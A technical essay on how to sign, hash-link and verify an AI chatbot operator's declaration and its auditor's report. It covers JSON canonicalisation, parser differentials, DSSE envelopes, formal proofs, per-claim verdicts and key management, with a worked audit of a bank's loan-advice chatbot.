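"Canonical JSON" can mean something other than JCS. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing the responses of language-model services, uses JCS, which treats 1 and 1.0 as the same number. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a protocol for AI agents, has its own sorting procedure, and how it treats 1 and 1.0 depends on how the program represented the number beforehand. According to its specification, verification also fails if programmers handle null values or omitted empty fields differently. The bank should name JCS in its declaration, next to SHA-256 in the "hash_method" field.

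The mismatches above look exactly like tampering. To find out whether someone rewrote 0.3 as 0.30 or raised it to 1.3, a relying party has to compare the two texts, which requires a copy of the one the auditor hashed. A false mismatch wastes time and may damage an honest operator's reputation, but it at least leads somebody to investigate.

### When two programs read the same bytes differently

A worse outcome is that every check passes but readers still disagree about what the document says. Suppose a dishonest operator writes "temperature" twice in the same object, first with the range [0, 0.3] and then with [0, 1.5]. The auditor's software keeps the first value and the customer's keeps the second. If both hash the file as they received it, they get the same digest, and the signature verifies for both. The operator can then run the chatbot at temperatures up to 1.5, where its output is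 more erratic, and justify this with the same declaration that the auditor approved believing the limit was 0.3.

JSON parsers differ in which value they keep when a key is repeated. Trail of Bits' *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025) reports that most keep the last value, but that seven of 49 parsers surveyed by the security firm Bishop Fox kept the first. Go's standard parser also ignored capitalization, so a later key spelled "Temperature" could override "temperature". A stricter replacement has since become the default, according to *encoding/json/v2 Waited Five and a Half Years to Become Go’s Default*. In *Cross-language fuzzing framework for JSON parsers*, Kivalo and Ginzboorg (2026) ran malformed and ambiguous JSON through 41 parsers from ten languages and two database engines, and found exploitable discrepancies in 59.7% of parser pairs.

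JCS forbids duplicate keys, but many canonicalisers cannot enforce this rule because they run after an ordinary parser has already discarded one of the two values. An outsider can exploit this by inserting a duplicate key with a different value into a signed file. The verifying program's parser discards the insertion, rebuilds the original canonical form and accepts the signature, while another program reads the inserted value. The firm X41 D-Sec audited in-toto, a framework for signed supply-chain records, over three weeks in February 2023, according to in-toto's *Security Audit '23*. One of its findings, listed on the in-toto issue tracker, is that differences in JSON parsing can let one signature verify for different payloads. X41 classed the finding as informational.

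A similar confusion in XML, an older format, let attackers log in to websites as other people. Under the SAML standard, an employer's login service sends a website a signed XML statement of who the user is. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* describes two flaws in ruby-saml, a library that websites use to check these statements. The signature covers a short block of data containing the digest of the user statement. ruby-saml read some parts of the file with one parser and some with another, and two researchers independently worked out how to add an extra signature block that only one parser would find. The library then verified a genuine signature on one block but compared the user statement with a digest from the other block, which nobody had signed. An attacker with a single valid signature from an organisation could log in as anyone there. GitHub's researchers found an exploitable case in GitLab,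 a widely used software development platform.

The maintainer released the fix, version 1.18.0, in March 2025, keeping both parsers so as not to break existing software. According to GitHub's analysis, two parsers would have been safe if the library had taken the digest from the block whose signature it had verified. An older branch received its own fix in version 1.12.4. NVD's *CVE-2025-25292* (2025), an entry in the US vulnerability database, excluded that version from the affected releases, but Averlon's *CVE-2025-66567* records that the fix was incomplete. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66568* (2025) adds that canonicalising invalid XML could return an empty string, which the library hashed as if canonicalisation had succeeded. Version 1.18.0 also fixes these problems.

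An audit report has the same two-step structure, in which the auditor's signature covers the report and the report contains h_D. A checking program must therefore read h_D from the exact bytes whose signature it has verified.

### Signing the bytes as sent

The other remedy is for the signer to turn the document into bytes once and sign those bytes, which everyone then passes on unchanged. Latacora (2019) recommends this in an essay on signing JSON, noting that the signer can include the exact bytes if a verifier needs them.

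JSON Web Signature (JWS) is a widely used standard that works this way. The signer converts a header and the document to base64url, an encoding that represents any bytes as letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, and joins them with a dot. Fujie and Suzuki (2026) explain in *A Security Analysis of Verifiable Credential Verification Pipelines* that the signature covers that text exactly as transmitted. They compared two credential formats that need no canonicalisation with one that must canonicalise a linked-data graph. In the linked-data format, a malicious file of 527 bytes took 278 times as long to process as the baseline, and one of 1,196 bytes took 13.5 seconds. The other two formats resisted every attack in the tests. These timings don't apply to JCS, because it is far simpler than graph canonicalisation and needs only about n log n comparisons to sort n keys.

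The Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) also signs exact bytes. *DSSE Protocol* (2024) defines the signature as Sign(PAE(type, body)). PAE stands for pre-authentication encoding, which joins five fields with single spaces:

- DSSEv1, the name and version of the format.
- The length of the type in bytes, as an ordinary decimal number.
- The type, a string that identifies both the encoding of the document and its meaning.
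- The length of the body in bytes.
- The body, which is the document exactly as the signer wrote it.

The published test vector has the body "hello world" and a web address as its type:

```
DSSEv1 29 http://example.com/HelloWorld 11 hello world
```

Putting each field's length before it shows where the field ends. Otherwise, the type "x y" with the body "z" would produce the same text as the type "x" with the body "y z". The lengths make the first "3 x y 1 z" and the second "1 x 3 y z".

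The signature covers the type so that nobody can pass off one kind of document as another, such as an internal test record as a declaration if an operator signs both with the same key. The protocol therefore recommends a specific type over a general one such as application/json. *AEX* prevents the same substitution with JCS by putting a tag such as AEX-RESP-V1 in front of the canonical form.

The finished envelope is usually a small JSON file that holds the type, the base64-encoded body and one or more signatures. Sigstore's *package dsse* uses the same fields and the same formula. The envelope can also name the key, but the signature doesn't cover this hint, so software may use it only to narrow which trusted keys to try.

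DSSE's designers avoid canonicalisation because it gives attackers more code to attack. A JCS verifier must parse the document before checking the signature, so anyone on the internet can send its parser hostile input. Kivalo and Ginzboorg found five ways to make software crash or stall with such input, including one that used only deeply nested lists and objects. A DSSE verifier decodes the simple outer envelope, checks the signature, and only then parses the body. It must pass the verified bytes directly to the rest of the program, because the ruby-saml problem could return if another component reopened the envelope and extracted the body with a different parser. in-toto has adopted DSSE for similar reasons, and Google Summer of Code's *in-toto* project page says that canonicalisation "should be avoided for security reasons".

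DSSE also exists because many JWS libraries have been insecure. A JWS header states which signature algorithm to use, and *Notary V2*, an old draft for signing software containers, notes that attackers have bypassed verification by setting the algorithm to "none". More recently, Intruder's *CVE-2026-96760* (2026) describes a function in the Authlib library that reported documents as verified without checking any signature. In DSSE, the signer and verifier agree on the algorithm in advance, so attackers can't set it to "none", but a programmer can still forget to call the verification function.

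Signing a declaration's exact bytes stops outsiders from inserting a second "temperature" key, but the operator can still write the key twice, with different values, before signing. Readers therefore still need a parser that rejects duplicate keys.

### The case for canonical form

Rundgren and colleagues designed JCS so that a JSON document remains ordinary JSON after signing, which they say simplifies system design, documentation and logging. A DSSE envelope instead stores the document in base64, which turns "hello world" into "aGVsbG8gd29ybGQ=". A journalist who opens a declaration stored this way sees a page of unreadable characters and can't search it for a word like "temperature".

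Canonical form also lets an organisation rebuild a document from the separate fields that databases often store instead of the original file. PostgreSQL's binary JSON type, for example, discards the original spacing and key order. If the bank and its auditor use JCS, either can reassemble last year's declaration from such a database and recompute h_D. Someone would have to keep the original file for as long as anyone might want to check the hash if h_D depended on arbitrary formatting.

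Some of the hostility to canonicalisation comes from the long history of trouble with XML signatures. A reply in *Plain text JSON digital signatures*, a thread on an Internet standards mailing list, attributes much of this trouble to confusion about which part of a document the signature covered and what it meant, rather than to canonicalisation. The main ruby-saml flaws fit this description, since the canonicaliser correctly processed the wrong block. The empty-string flaw, however, is a failure of canonicalisation itself. *JWS/CT* (2021), an IETF draft, was designed to combine the advantages of both methods by computing a JWS signature over the JCS form while leaving the JSON readable.

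CBOR is a compact binary format similar to JSON that avoids some of JSON's problems. It has 64-bit integers, and it can store a digest as 32 bytes, where JSON needs a string of 64 characters. But it permits several encodings of the same value. The number 10 fits in one byte, but a program could also store it in two, three, five or nine. Deterministic CBOR, a set of rules in the CBOR standard, requires the shortest encoding and sorts keys by their encoded bytes. The integer 1 and the floating-point number 1.0 remain distinct, so an application has to decide whether to treat them as equal. mdoc, the mobile identity format in Fujie and Suzuki's comparison, uses CBOR but signs the transmitted bytes, so it needs no canonicalisation. CBOR suits phones and hardware devices, but it is a poor choice for a declaration that customers and journalists should be able to read in a text editor.

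### What to use for a declaration and for a PDF report

For a declaration, the bank can combine the two methods, because the output of JCS is itself valid JSON:

1. The bank converts the declaration to canonical form, which gives the bytes D, and computes h_D = H(D).
2. It puts exactly those bytes into a DSSE envelope and signs them.
3. A relying party verifies the signature on D, parses D, and canonicalises the result. If the output differs from D by even one byte, the relying party rejects the declaration.

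The last step enforces Brömme's condition and catches several of the failures above. A parser that drops a duplicate key produces a shorter text than D. A seed of 2^53 + 1 becomes 2^53, and an unquoted 4.20 becomes 4.2, provided the canonicaliser follows the RFC. The step can't detect a reordered list or the second spelling of é, because both are already canonical. The bank can publish an indented copy for people to read, as long as software relies on the signed bytes.

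A relying party who has the envelope can also check the signature and h_D without a canonicaliser, and needs one only for the comparison in step 3. Someone who has only a database record can use JCS to recover D.

A PDF report should be hashed as its exact bytes, because PDF has no generally accepted canonical form and opening and re-saving a file can change its dates and internal structure. The auditor should sign the finished file as it is, and anyone who archives it should keep that file, not a re-saved or printed version. Software can't reliably extract a digest from a PDF's text and layout, so the auditor should also put h_D and the numbered findings in a short JSON record, and encode and sign that record in the same way as the declaration.

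## Linking the audit report to the declaration

Financial auditors already use digests to identify the files they have audited. The Dutch institute of accountants (NBA) says on the web page for its *Reporting Package Hash Generator* that auditors authenticated every page of paper accounts. Listed companies in the EU now file their accounts electronically, often as a ZIP file. PwC's *Independent Auditor's Report* (2024) on the Hungarian haulage company Waberer's gives the name and SHA-256 digest of the company's file in its first sentence. The bank's auditor can identify the chatbot's declaration in the same way.

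### The basic construction and its variants

The operator puts the declaration's structured data into a canonical form and signs it with its private key. The auditor computes a digest of the canonical form of the copy it examined, includes the digest in the audit report, and signs the report with its own private key. A relying party checks both signatures and confirms that the digest in the report matches the signed declaration.

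There are several other ways to tie the two documents together:

| Variant | Who signs what |
| --- | --- |
| Digest of the declaration alone | The auditor signs A, which contains H(D) |
| Digest of the signed declaration | The auditor signs A, which contains H(D ‖ σ_O) |
| Countersignature | The operator and the auditor both sign D |
| Joint manifest | Both sign a short file M, which contains H(D) and H(A) |
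| Link record | One party signs a short file L, which contains H(D) and H(A) |

Hashing the signature along with the declaration proves that the operator had signed D before the auditor finished the report. But if the bank signs the same text again, for instance with a quantum-resistant scheme, the digest no longer matches. Hashing the whole envelope is worse because, in the architecture of Birkholz and colleagues, the receipt from a transparency log goes into an unsigned part of the envelope, so registering the declaration would break its link with the audit report. It is better for the auditor to hash D alone, verify σ_O, and put a fingerprint of the operator's public key in A.

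A countersignature takes the least work, but it gives the auditor nowhere to record findings. The bank's declaration contains three claims, and an auditor's signature under it looks like agreement with all three. An auditor who disagrees with one of them can only refuse to sign.

With a joint manifest, neither party can later deny knowing about the other's document. However, the operator can block an unfavourable report by not signing. The standard of Birkholz and colleagues covers only statements with a single issuer, so the parties could not register a jointly signed manifest as one statement. CycloneDX's *Attestations* describes a similar arrangement for the bill-of-materials format. One file holds the claims, the evidence, the assessor's conclusions and an executive's affirmation. Each part can have its own signature, and another signature can cover the whole file. A single file is easy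 to pass on, but the parties have to issue a new version after every retest.

Either party can add a link record later without changing D or A. The link record should not replace the digest in A, because without that digest the bank could sign a link record that paired last year's favourable report with this year's declaration.

Issuers can also agree on a common identifier for a product, which Birkholz and colleagues use to group statements about it. The identifier helps a journalist find every report on the chatbot. But versions 4.2 and 4.3 might share it, so a reader needs the digest to tell which version the auditor examined.

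### Why the documents can't contain each other's digests

The bank might want the declaration to contain h_A, so that anyone who finds the declaration can identify the report. But inserting h_A into D changes h_D. The auditor then has to update h_D in A, which changes h_A, and so on.

Both digests can be right only if h_D solves x = F(x), where F(x) is the result of putting x into A, hashing A, putting that digest into D, and hashing D. With a good hash function, F behaves like a random function, so each of the 2^256 possible values of x is a solution with probability 2^-256. On average one solution exists, but finding it would take about 2^256 attempts, which is 2^128 times as many as finding a collision.

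The Dutch accountants met this problem because the auditor's opinion can go into the same ZIP file as the accounts. NBA's *An approach to determine the identity and integrity of an ESEF reporting* sets out their method, which leaves the opinion out of the hash. This works as long as everyone leaves out the same file, but the hash then doesn't protect the opinion, so the opinion needs its own signature.

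It is simpler to create the chatbot's documents in order. The bank signs D, the auditor signs A with h_D in it, and the bank then signs a link record L containing both h_D and h_A, so neither D nor A has to change. D can contain the web address where L will appear, because the address does not depend on what is later put there. When the bank writes the declaration for version 4.3, it can also include the digest of the report on version 4.2.

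The auditor's report consists of a PDF and a short JSON record of the findings. The auditor, too, has to work in order, finishing the PDF before the record because the record includes the PDF's digest.

### What an attacker would have to do

Suppose an attacker wants a relying party to accept a declaration D* with an audit report A*, although the auditor never signed a report on D*. The auditor's signature on A* has to verify, and A* has to contain H(D*). There are two cases:

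- The auditor never signed A*. Then the attacker has forged a signature.
- The auditor did sign A*. Then A* contains the digest h_D of a different declaration D, which the auditor examined. Since the check passes, H(D*) = h_D = H(D), and the attacker has found a collision.

The attacker's chance of success is therefore at most the chance of forging a signature plus the chance of finding a collision. This argument does not use the operator's private key, so it also holds when the operator is the attacker, but it fails if someone steals the auditor's key.

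The link also fails if the auditor copies h_D from the operator's cover letter, so the auditor has to compute the digest itself. Otherwise, a dishonest bank could hand over a modest declaration with the digest of an inflated one, without needing a forgery or a collision.

### A formal version of the argument

Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves similar results for audit trails in fields such as clinical trials and finance. An event E might be one answer from a model or one random assignment of a patient to a treatment. The system picks out k parts of the event with encoding functions φ_0, …, φ_{k−1}, hashes each part, and signs the list of digests:

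f_i = H(φ_i(E)), ev = (f_0, …, f_{k−1}), σ = Sign(sk, ev)

In Kao's experience, 8 to 12 fields are enough for most clinical and pharmaceutical work. Twelve 256-bit digests take 384 bytes, whether the event involved a one-line question or a brain scan. The size is deliberately fixed because the length of an ordinary log entry can reveal what kind of event it records.

An audit report fits this scheme if the "event" is a declaration together with the auditor's findings on it. Then k = 2, φ_0 returns D, and φ_1 returns the findings.

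Kao defines security through games, as cryptographers usually do. An adversary, meaning any program with realistic computing power, receives the public key and can request signed evidence for any events of its choice. Its advantage is the probability that it wins the game. ε_H is the best advantage in finding a hash collision, and ε_S is the best advantage in forging a signature.

- Evidence binding: the adversary wins by producing one signed item that verifies for two different events. Its advantage is at most k·ε_H.
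- Tamper detection: the adversary wins by producing a valid item for an event it never requested evidence for. Its advantage is at most k·ε_H + ε_S.
- Non-equivocation: the system links items into a chain by computing ℓ_j = H(ℓ_{j−1} ‖ ev_j), starting from a string of zeros. The adversary wins by producing two different sequences with the same end value. Its advantage is at most n·ε_H, where n is the length of the longer sequence.

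Evidence binding is proved by finding a hash collision. If one item verifies for two different events E and E′, then H(φ_i(E)) = H(φ_i(E′)) for every i. Kao requires the encodings of different events to differ in at least one field, so for some i the two inputs to H differ and form a collision. The factor k arises because Kao guesses this i at random. Comparing all k pairs of inputs would make the guess unnecessary, so the advantage is at most ε_H. The proof of tamper detection splits into the same two cases as the argument above.

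Canonical JSON can break this requirement on the encoding functions, for example by writing two different long random seeds identically. An auditor's report on one declaration would then also match another, even without a hash collision.

Kao's proof of non-equivocation has a gap when the sequences differ in length. Tracing the two chains back from their equal end values leads either to two different inputs with the same digest, which is a collision, or to the start of the shorter chain, in which case some input in the longer one hashes to the starting string of zeros. An all-zero digest isn't a collision, so the theorem also needs the assumption that nobody can find an input that produces one. This assumption is safe for SHA-256, and hashing the chain's length into the end value would make it unnecessary. The term "non-equivocation" also somewhat overstates the result, because an operator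 can still keep two chains with different end values and show them to different people, and only a shared public record would expose this.

Kao tested a prototype on invented events, using a server with 16 cores. One thread produced about 35,000 signed items a second, at 28.4 microseconds each. All 16 cores produced about 280,000 a second, which Kao calls near-linear scaling, although it is only eight times as many. Checking an item took an average of 6.1 microseconds with 16 threads and 2.5 on a mid-range graphics card. A bank that wanted signed evidence for every answer its chatbot gave might need this speed, but an auditor who signs a few reports a year does not.

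The model has a single signer and does not cover an attacker who steals the signing key partway through. It also leaves the choice of encoding functions to whoever designs the system. Kao's company, Codebat Technologies, has applied for patents on some implementation details. An operator should check those applications before copying the design.

### The same link in software distribution

In in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a signed statement about software has four fields:

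- `_type`: the version of the format.
- `subject`: the digests, and optionally the names, of the files that the statement concerns.
- `predicateType`: the kind of statement, such as a build record or a vulnerability scan.
- `predicate`: the contents.

For an audit report, the subject would contain h_D, the predicate type would identify it as an AI audit report, and the predicate would contain the findings.

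SLSA, a framework that grades how well suppliers protect their software, also uses this format. Its *Verification Summary* describes a signed statement from a verifier who has checked a software package, along with other signed statements about it, against a written policy. The statement contains the package's digest, the verifier's identity, the policy, the result (PASSED or FAILED) and the security levels reached. It can also list the digests of all the statements the verifier checked.

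A consumer organisation could issue a summary like this for the chatbot. Its subject would be h_D, and its list of checked statements would include h_A. A customer's phone would then need to verify only one signature. The software supplier also benefits, because users can rely on the summary without seeing confidential details of how the supplier builds its products. The disadvantage is that users must trust the verifier, and SLSA warns that a summary gives no protection if someone has compromised the verifier.

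### What the proofs leave out

The proofs assume that the checking software knows what kind of document it has, which signatures to expect and which hash function to use. Real systems can get any of these wrong.

*Document types.* According to its specification, in-toto matches subjects "purely by digest, regardless of content type". Suppose the auditor signs a record confirming that it has received the declaration with digest h_D. Software that checks only the signature and the digest could accept this record as an audit report, because both are valid. The signed data should therefore include its own document type and the type of the document that the digest identifies. Birkholz and colleagues require a type label on every statement.

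*Stripped signatures.* In a DSSE envelope, each signature covers the body but not the other signatures, so anyone can delete one and the rest will still verify. If the bank signs with both an elliptic-curve scheme and a quantum-resistant one, an attacker who can break the elliptic-curve scheme could change the text, forge that signature and delete the other. An outsider could also replace the bank's signature on D with their own, and H(D) would still match the audit report. To prevent this, the relying party must decide in advance which signatures to require. The key fingerprint in A helps because it identifies the key that signed the declaration the auditor examined.

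The opening sentence of KPMG's *Independent Auditor's Report* (2025) on the Lithuanian company Invalda INVL identifies the accounts by a 16-character "ParsePort generated hashcode" without naming the algorithm. The code has the same length and form as those from the Dutch accountants' tool, so it may come from the same method, but a reader would have to guess.

The Dutch method also has a weakness, because it keeps only the last 16 characters of the encoded SHA-256 digest, or 88 bits. By the birthday bound, finding a collision takes about 2^44 (18 trillion) attempts, which is well within reach of a computer with a good graphics card. A dishonest company could therefore prepare two versions of its accounts with the same code.

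Naming the hash algorithm isn't always enough, because an in-toto subject can list digests from several hash functions and matches if any one of them agrees. If the list includes SHA-1 and the checking software accepts it, an attacker only has to defeat SHA-1. An example in SLSA (2025) gives only a Git commit digest, which is the length of a SHA-1 digest. For the declaration, the relying party should require a full SHA-256 digest and ignore any others.

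### A verdict on each claim

The auditor's signature is equally valid whether the report confirms every claim or rejects them all. If the bank's website displays "Independently audited, signature verified", customers will probably assume the auditor confirmed everything in the declaration.

A one-word result causes the same problem. Oracle's example of a verification summary from its tool Macaron reads PASSED, with an empty list of security levels. The policy in the summary required a single check on where the package came from, so PASSED means only that the package passed that check.

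Financial auditors deal with this by giving separate opinions. In its report on Waberer's, PwC gave one opinion on the financial statements, another on the business report and a third on the electronic format, and stated that its opinion on the financial statements did not cover the business report. It also said that "reasonable assurance" was a high level of assurance but did not guarantee that the audit would find every material misstatement.

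The bank's auditor should likewise give a verdict on every numbered claim:

- Confirmed: the auditor tested the claim by a stated method, and the result met the claim.
- Rejected: the result fell short of the claim or contradicted it.
- Not examined: the auditor reached no conclusion, and gives the reason.

Each tested claim also needs a record of the test method, the auditor's access, the test dates, and, if the auditor confirmed the claim, an expiry date. A rejection shouldn't expire, because the bank could then wait for it to lapse.

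One signature over the complete list of verdicts prevents the bank from publishing only the favourable ones, provided that the list includes every claim in the declaration. If the auditor signed each verdict separately, the bank could publish some and leave out the others.

The CycloneDX format lets an assessor score how far the organisation meets a requirement and, separately, how confident the assessor is in that score. In the format's example, these are 0.8 and 1, so the assessor is certain that the organisation only partly meets the requirement. The format also has fields for counter-evidence and for the date a piece of evidence expires.

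An auditor's reservations have to go in the verdict itself because, under SLSA's parsing rules, software must ignore any field it doesn't recognise. If an auditor wrote "confirmed" and put a reservation in an unusual field called "caveat", some programs would display the verdict without the reservation.

### What evaluation reports omit

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. It scored how fully each report covered nine topics, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive information). The average score was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested and 1.15 for how they had tested it, but only 0.35 for the access and resources they had and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes who chose the evaluators and who paid them.

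Seven of the 20 reports specified the evaluators' resources, such as their level of access, computing power or time. Three covered selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, but mostly for the people hired to provide human comparison scores. None stated when its findings would become out of date, for example after the model was trained further or people began using it differently.

The scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the evaluation was. A report could get full marks on outside review by stating that it had none. Many of the 20 were developers' reports on their own models, so the results don't show how independent auditors in particular behave. The omissions still matter for a linked report. If the auditor spent two days with a chat window and had no access to the prompt, a customer should know that before relying on the word "confirmed".

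Staufer and colleagues propose an "audit card" that covers the auditors' identity, the audit's scope and methods, the auditors' access and resources, the integrity of the process, and any review of the work. For each, the auditor should also give justifications, assumptions and limitations. They acknowledge that auditors often lack the time for this and can fill in a card untruthfully. A signature at least makes the auditor answerable for what the card contains.

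### The chatbot's audit report

Here is the JSON record from the bank's auditor, an invented firm called Example Assurance. The symbol h_R stands for the digest of the full PDF report, and k_O for the fingerprint of the bank's public key.

```json
{
  "type": "ai-audit-report",
  "auditor": "Example Assurance",
  "signed_on": "2026-11-27",
  "subject": {
    "type": "ai-declaration",
    "system": "loan-advice-chatbot",
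    "version": "4.2",
    "digest": { "sha256": "h_D" },
    "operator_key": "k_O"
  },
  "full_report": { "sha256": "h_R" },
  "files_hashed_by_auditor": [
    "weights", "tokenizer", "tools", "filters", "prompt_template"
  ],
  "independence": {
    "chosen_by": "Example Bank",
    "paid_by": "Example Bank",
    "other_work_for_bank": "None"
  },
  "findings": [
    {
      "claim": 1,
      "verdict": "confirmed",
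      "method": "1,000 secret questions; 994 correct",
      "access": "Test copy on the bank's servers",
      "tested": ["2026-11-09", "2026-11-13"],
      "expires": "2027-02-13"
    },
    {
      "claim": 2,
      "verdict": "not examined",
      "reason": "Bank withheld the loan server's permission settings"
    },
    {
      "claim": 3,
      "verdict": "rejected",
      "method": "500 secret conversations; adviser offered in 471",
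      "access": "Test copy on the bank's servers",
      "tested": ["2026-11-16", "2026-11-20"]
    }
  ]
}
```

The auditor hashed the files on the test copy and compared the results with the declaration. Without this step, h_D would show which text the auditor had read, but not whether the auditor had tested the system that the text describes.

In Claim 1, the bank promises that the chatbot will give the correct interest rate in at least 99% of test questions. The chatbot reached 99.4%, which satisfies the claim as worded. But it made six errors in 1,000 questions, so its true error rate on similar questions could be as high as about 1.2% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The test therefore doesn't establish 99% accuracy for customers in general.

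The auditor read the tool definitions to check claim 2 (that the chatbot cannot approve, refuse or alter a loan). No tool appeared to allow this, but the loan server's settings determine what each tool can do, and the bank did not disclose them. For claim 3, the chatbot offered a human adviser in 94.2% of the conversations about missed payments, below the declared 98%.

Suppose the bank rewrites the prompt to fix this. Under its change rules, it has to issue a new declaration D₂, and the auditor has to repeat the tests for claims 1 and 3. The auditor can sign a short supplement that contains H(D₂), h_A and the new verdicts. The supplement can carry over the verdict on claim 2 because the tool definitions still have the digest h_U.

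### Checking the two documents

A relying party, or more likely their software, can check the documents using the following steps, several of which come from SLSA's procedure for verification summaries.

1. Decide which auditors' and operators' keys to accept, and accept only SHA-256 digests.
2. Verify the auditor's signature on A, then parse exactly the bytes that it covers. Reject duplicate keys and any text that is not in canonical form.
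3. Check that A is an audit report and that its subject is a declaration.
4. Verify the operator's signature on D and parse D as in step 2. The key must match the fingerprint in A and belong to the operator named in D.
5. Compute H(D) and compare it with the digest in A.
6. Compare the system name and version in D with those that the service displays.
7. Check that D is in force and that neither party has withdrawn or replaced its document.
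8. Look up the verdict on each claim that matters. Treat a claim with a missing or expired verdict as not examined.

The genuine documents pass steps 1 to 7. The answer at step 8 depends on who is asking. Someone comparing interest rates can take claim 1 as confirmed until 13 February 2027, but someone who has missed a payment learns that the chatbot fails, at a higher rate than the bank declared, to offer a human adviser.

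Suppose the bank edits the declaration after the audit. It raises the upper temperature limit from 0.3 to 1.3, converts the text to canonical form and signs it again with the same key. The documents pass steps 1 to 4 because both signatures are valid, but H(D) no longer matches the digest in A, so step 5 fails.

In another case, someone changes the verdict on claim 3 from "rejected" to "confirmed". The declaration is unchanged, so its digest still matches, but step 2 fails because the auditor's signature covers every byte of A. The forger could sign the altered report with a new key under the name Example Assurance, but that key would not be among those accepted in step 1.

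Finally, suppose the bank hides the audit report and shows customers the record in which the auditor confirmed receiving the declaration. This record has a genuine signature and contains the correct h_D and k_O. Only step 3 exposes the substitution, because the record has the wrong type. Software that skipped this step would find no verdicts. If its programmer had treated an empty list as "no objections", it would display to the customer that the chatbot had passed.

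## Keys, identities and the auditor's independence

A relying party checking the two documents must first decide whose keys to accept, and it can't determine this from the documents. A valid signature shows only that someone used a particular private key. In October 2026 a researcher called Wayne sent browser makers the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with eight valid signatures. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), the keys belonged to eMudhra, an Indian company that browsers trusted to certify websites' identities. Wayne had obtained eMudhra's private keys, so the signatures were valid even though eMudhra hadn't signed the message.

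### From a key to a named organisation

The most common link between a key and a name is an X.509 certificate, a short file in which a certificate authority (CA) states that a public key belongs to a named subject between two dates, and signs the statement. Another CA usually certifies the first CA's key, and the chain ends at a root key that the makers of browsers, operating systems or document readers have built into their software. For the cheapest website certificates, the CA confirms only that the applicant controls a domain name. An auditor needs a document-signing certificate from a CA that has also checked company records.

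When a CA errs or loses its key, an impostor can get a valid certificate in the name of an organisation that has never dealt with that CA. eMudhra generated its eight keys with too little randomness, which let anyone forge a certificate for any website (Google, *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates*, 2026). Recovering a key took less than a second, according to Markovic's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026). Firefox and Chrome blocked the certificates on the day of Wayne's report, Apple two days later and Microsoft the day after that. Many other programs never check whether a CA has withdrawn a certificate, so they needed a software update. A home-made script for verifying audit reports could easily omit this check too. Mozilla's public compliance case on the incident, *eMudhra*, was still open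 on 10 November.

An electronic seal is a company's equivalent of a personal signature. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, a qualified seal requires a certified device to protect the private key and a certificate of the company's identity from a provider on a government's trusted list. Courts throughout the EU must presume that a document with such a seal is intact and comes from the company named, unless someone proves otherwise. A provider that certifies an impostor is liable for the damage unless it can show that it was not negligent, and the national supervisor can remove the provider from the list. A qualified seal is probably the strongest option for an auditor in the EU, although software elsewhere may not recognise the list.

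An organisation can also publish its key at a fixed address on its own website. Trust in the key then depends on the domain registrar, the web host and the CA that certifies the site, and perhaps none of them has checked who runs the company. A stranger can publish a different key by registering the domain if it lapses or by breaking into the web server. The site will normally show only the current key, so anyone checking a five-year-old report needs an archived copy of the old key.

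Sigstore, the open-source project behind the *model_signing* library, avoids long-lived keys altogether:

1. The signer logs in to an account with an identity provider such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub, which issues a signed token.
2. The signer's software generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's CA.
3. The CA issues a certificate that ties the key to the account's email address for ten minutes.
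4. The software signs the document, records the signature in a transparency log with proof of the time, and discards the private key.

The signing key no longer exists an hour after signing, so it can't be stolen then. But someone who takes over an employee's account can sign as that employee, and the firm will find out only if it watches the log for entries under its own addresses. The relying party also has to know which employees may sign for the firm. An auditor of Google that logs in with a Google account depends on Google to vouch for the auditor's identity.

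Legal-entity credentials identify the company directly. Financial regulators use the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for companies. The Global LEI Foundation authorises issuers to check a company and its representatives and give the company a signed credential, the vLEI. The company can then issue credentials to its staff, for example one that lets a named partner sign audit reports. If an issuer certifies an impostor, the false credential works until the issuer revokes it. The foundation can also withdraw the issuer's authority.

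An auditor can use two of these methods for the same key, such as a qualified seal and its own website. If the relying party checks both, an impostor would have to deceive or break into both.

### Expired, replaced and stolen keys

A signature made before the auditor's certificate expired can still be valid years later, but it is hard to prove when the auditor signed. The date in the report is not evidence, because someone who stole the auditor's key could write any date in a forged report.

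To accept a signature after the key has been stolen, the relying party needs independent evidence, such as a trusted timestamp from an outside service, that the signature existed before the earliest time at which a thief could have used the key. For example, a report timestamped in March is still acceptable if the key was stolen in June. Without such evidence, the relying party has to reject even a genuine report, because nobody can distinguish it from a forgery.

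Auditors usually discover the theft of a signing key some time after it happens, so they should announce the earliest date it could have happened. For eMudhra, that date is when each public key first became available, because the keys were weak from the start. Timestamps can't make any signature from such a key trustworthy. An auditor with such a key would have to search its records for the reports it actually issued and sign a list of their digests with a new key.

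A dishonest auditor might also disown an embarrassing report by claiming that its signing key was stolen. The timestamp discourages this because the auditor would have to date the theft before t_e, which would cast doubt on all its later reports as well.

Replacing keys regularly limits how many reports one theft can affect. A company can use its old key to sign a statement naming the new one, but a thief with the old key can do that too. The vLEI system therefore publishes a digest of the next public key in advance, while the company stores the matching private key separately. A thief who has only the current key can't produce another key with that digest.

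Old public keys have to remain available for checking old reports. The audit report contains a fingerprint of the operator's key, so an operator that re-signs the same declaration with a new key also has to publish a signed statement linking the two keys.

### Signatures that must last ten years

Suppose that in 2034 somebody learns to compute private keys from the public keys of a signature scheme now in use. They could then forge an audit report dated 2026. The discovery would compromise every key of that type at once, and outsiders might never learn when it happened.

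This danger now looks closer. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum (quantum-resistant) cryptography. The NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

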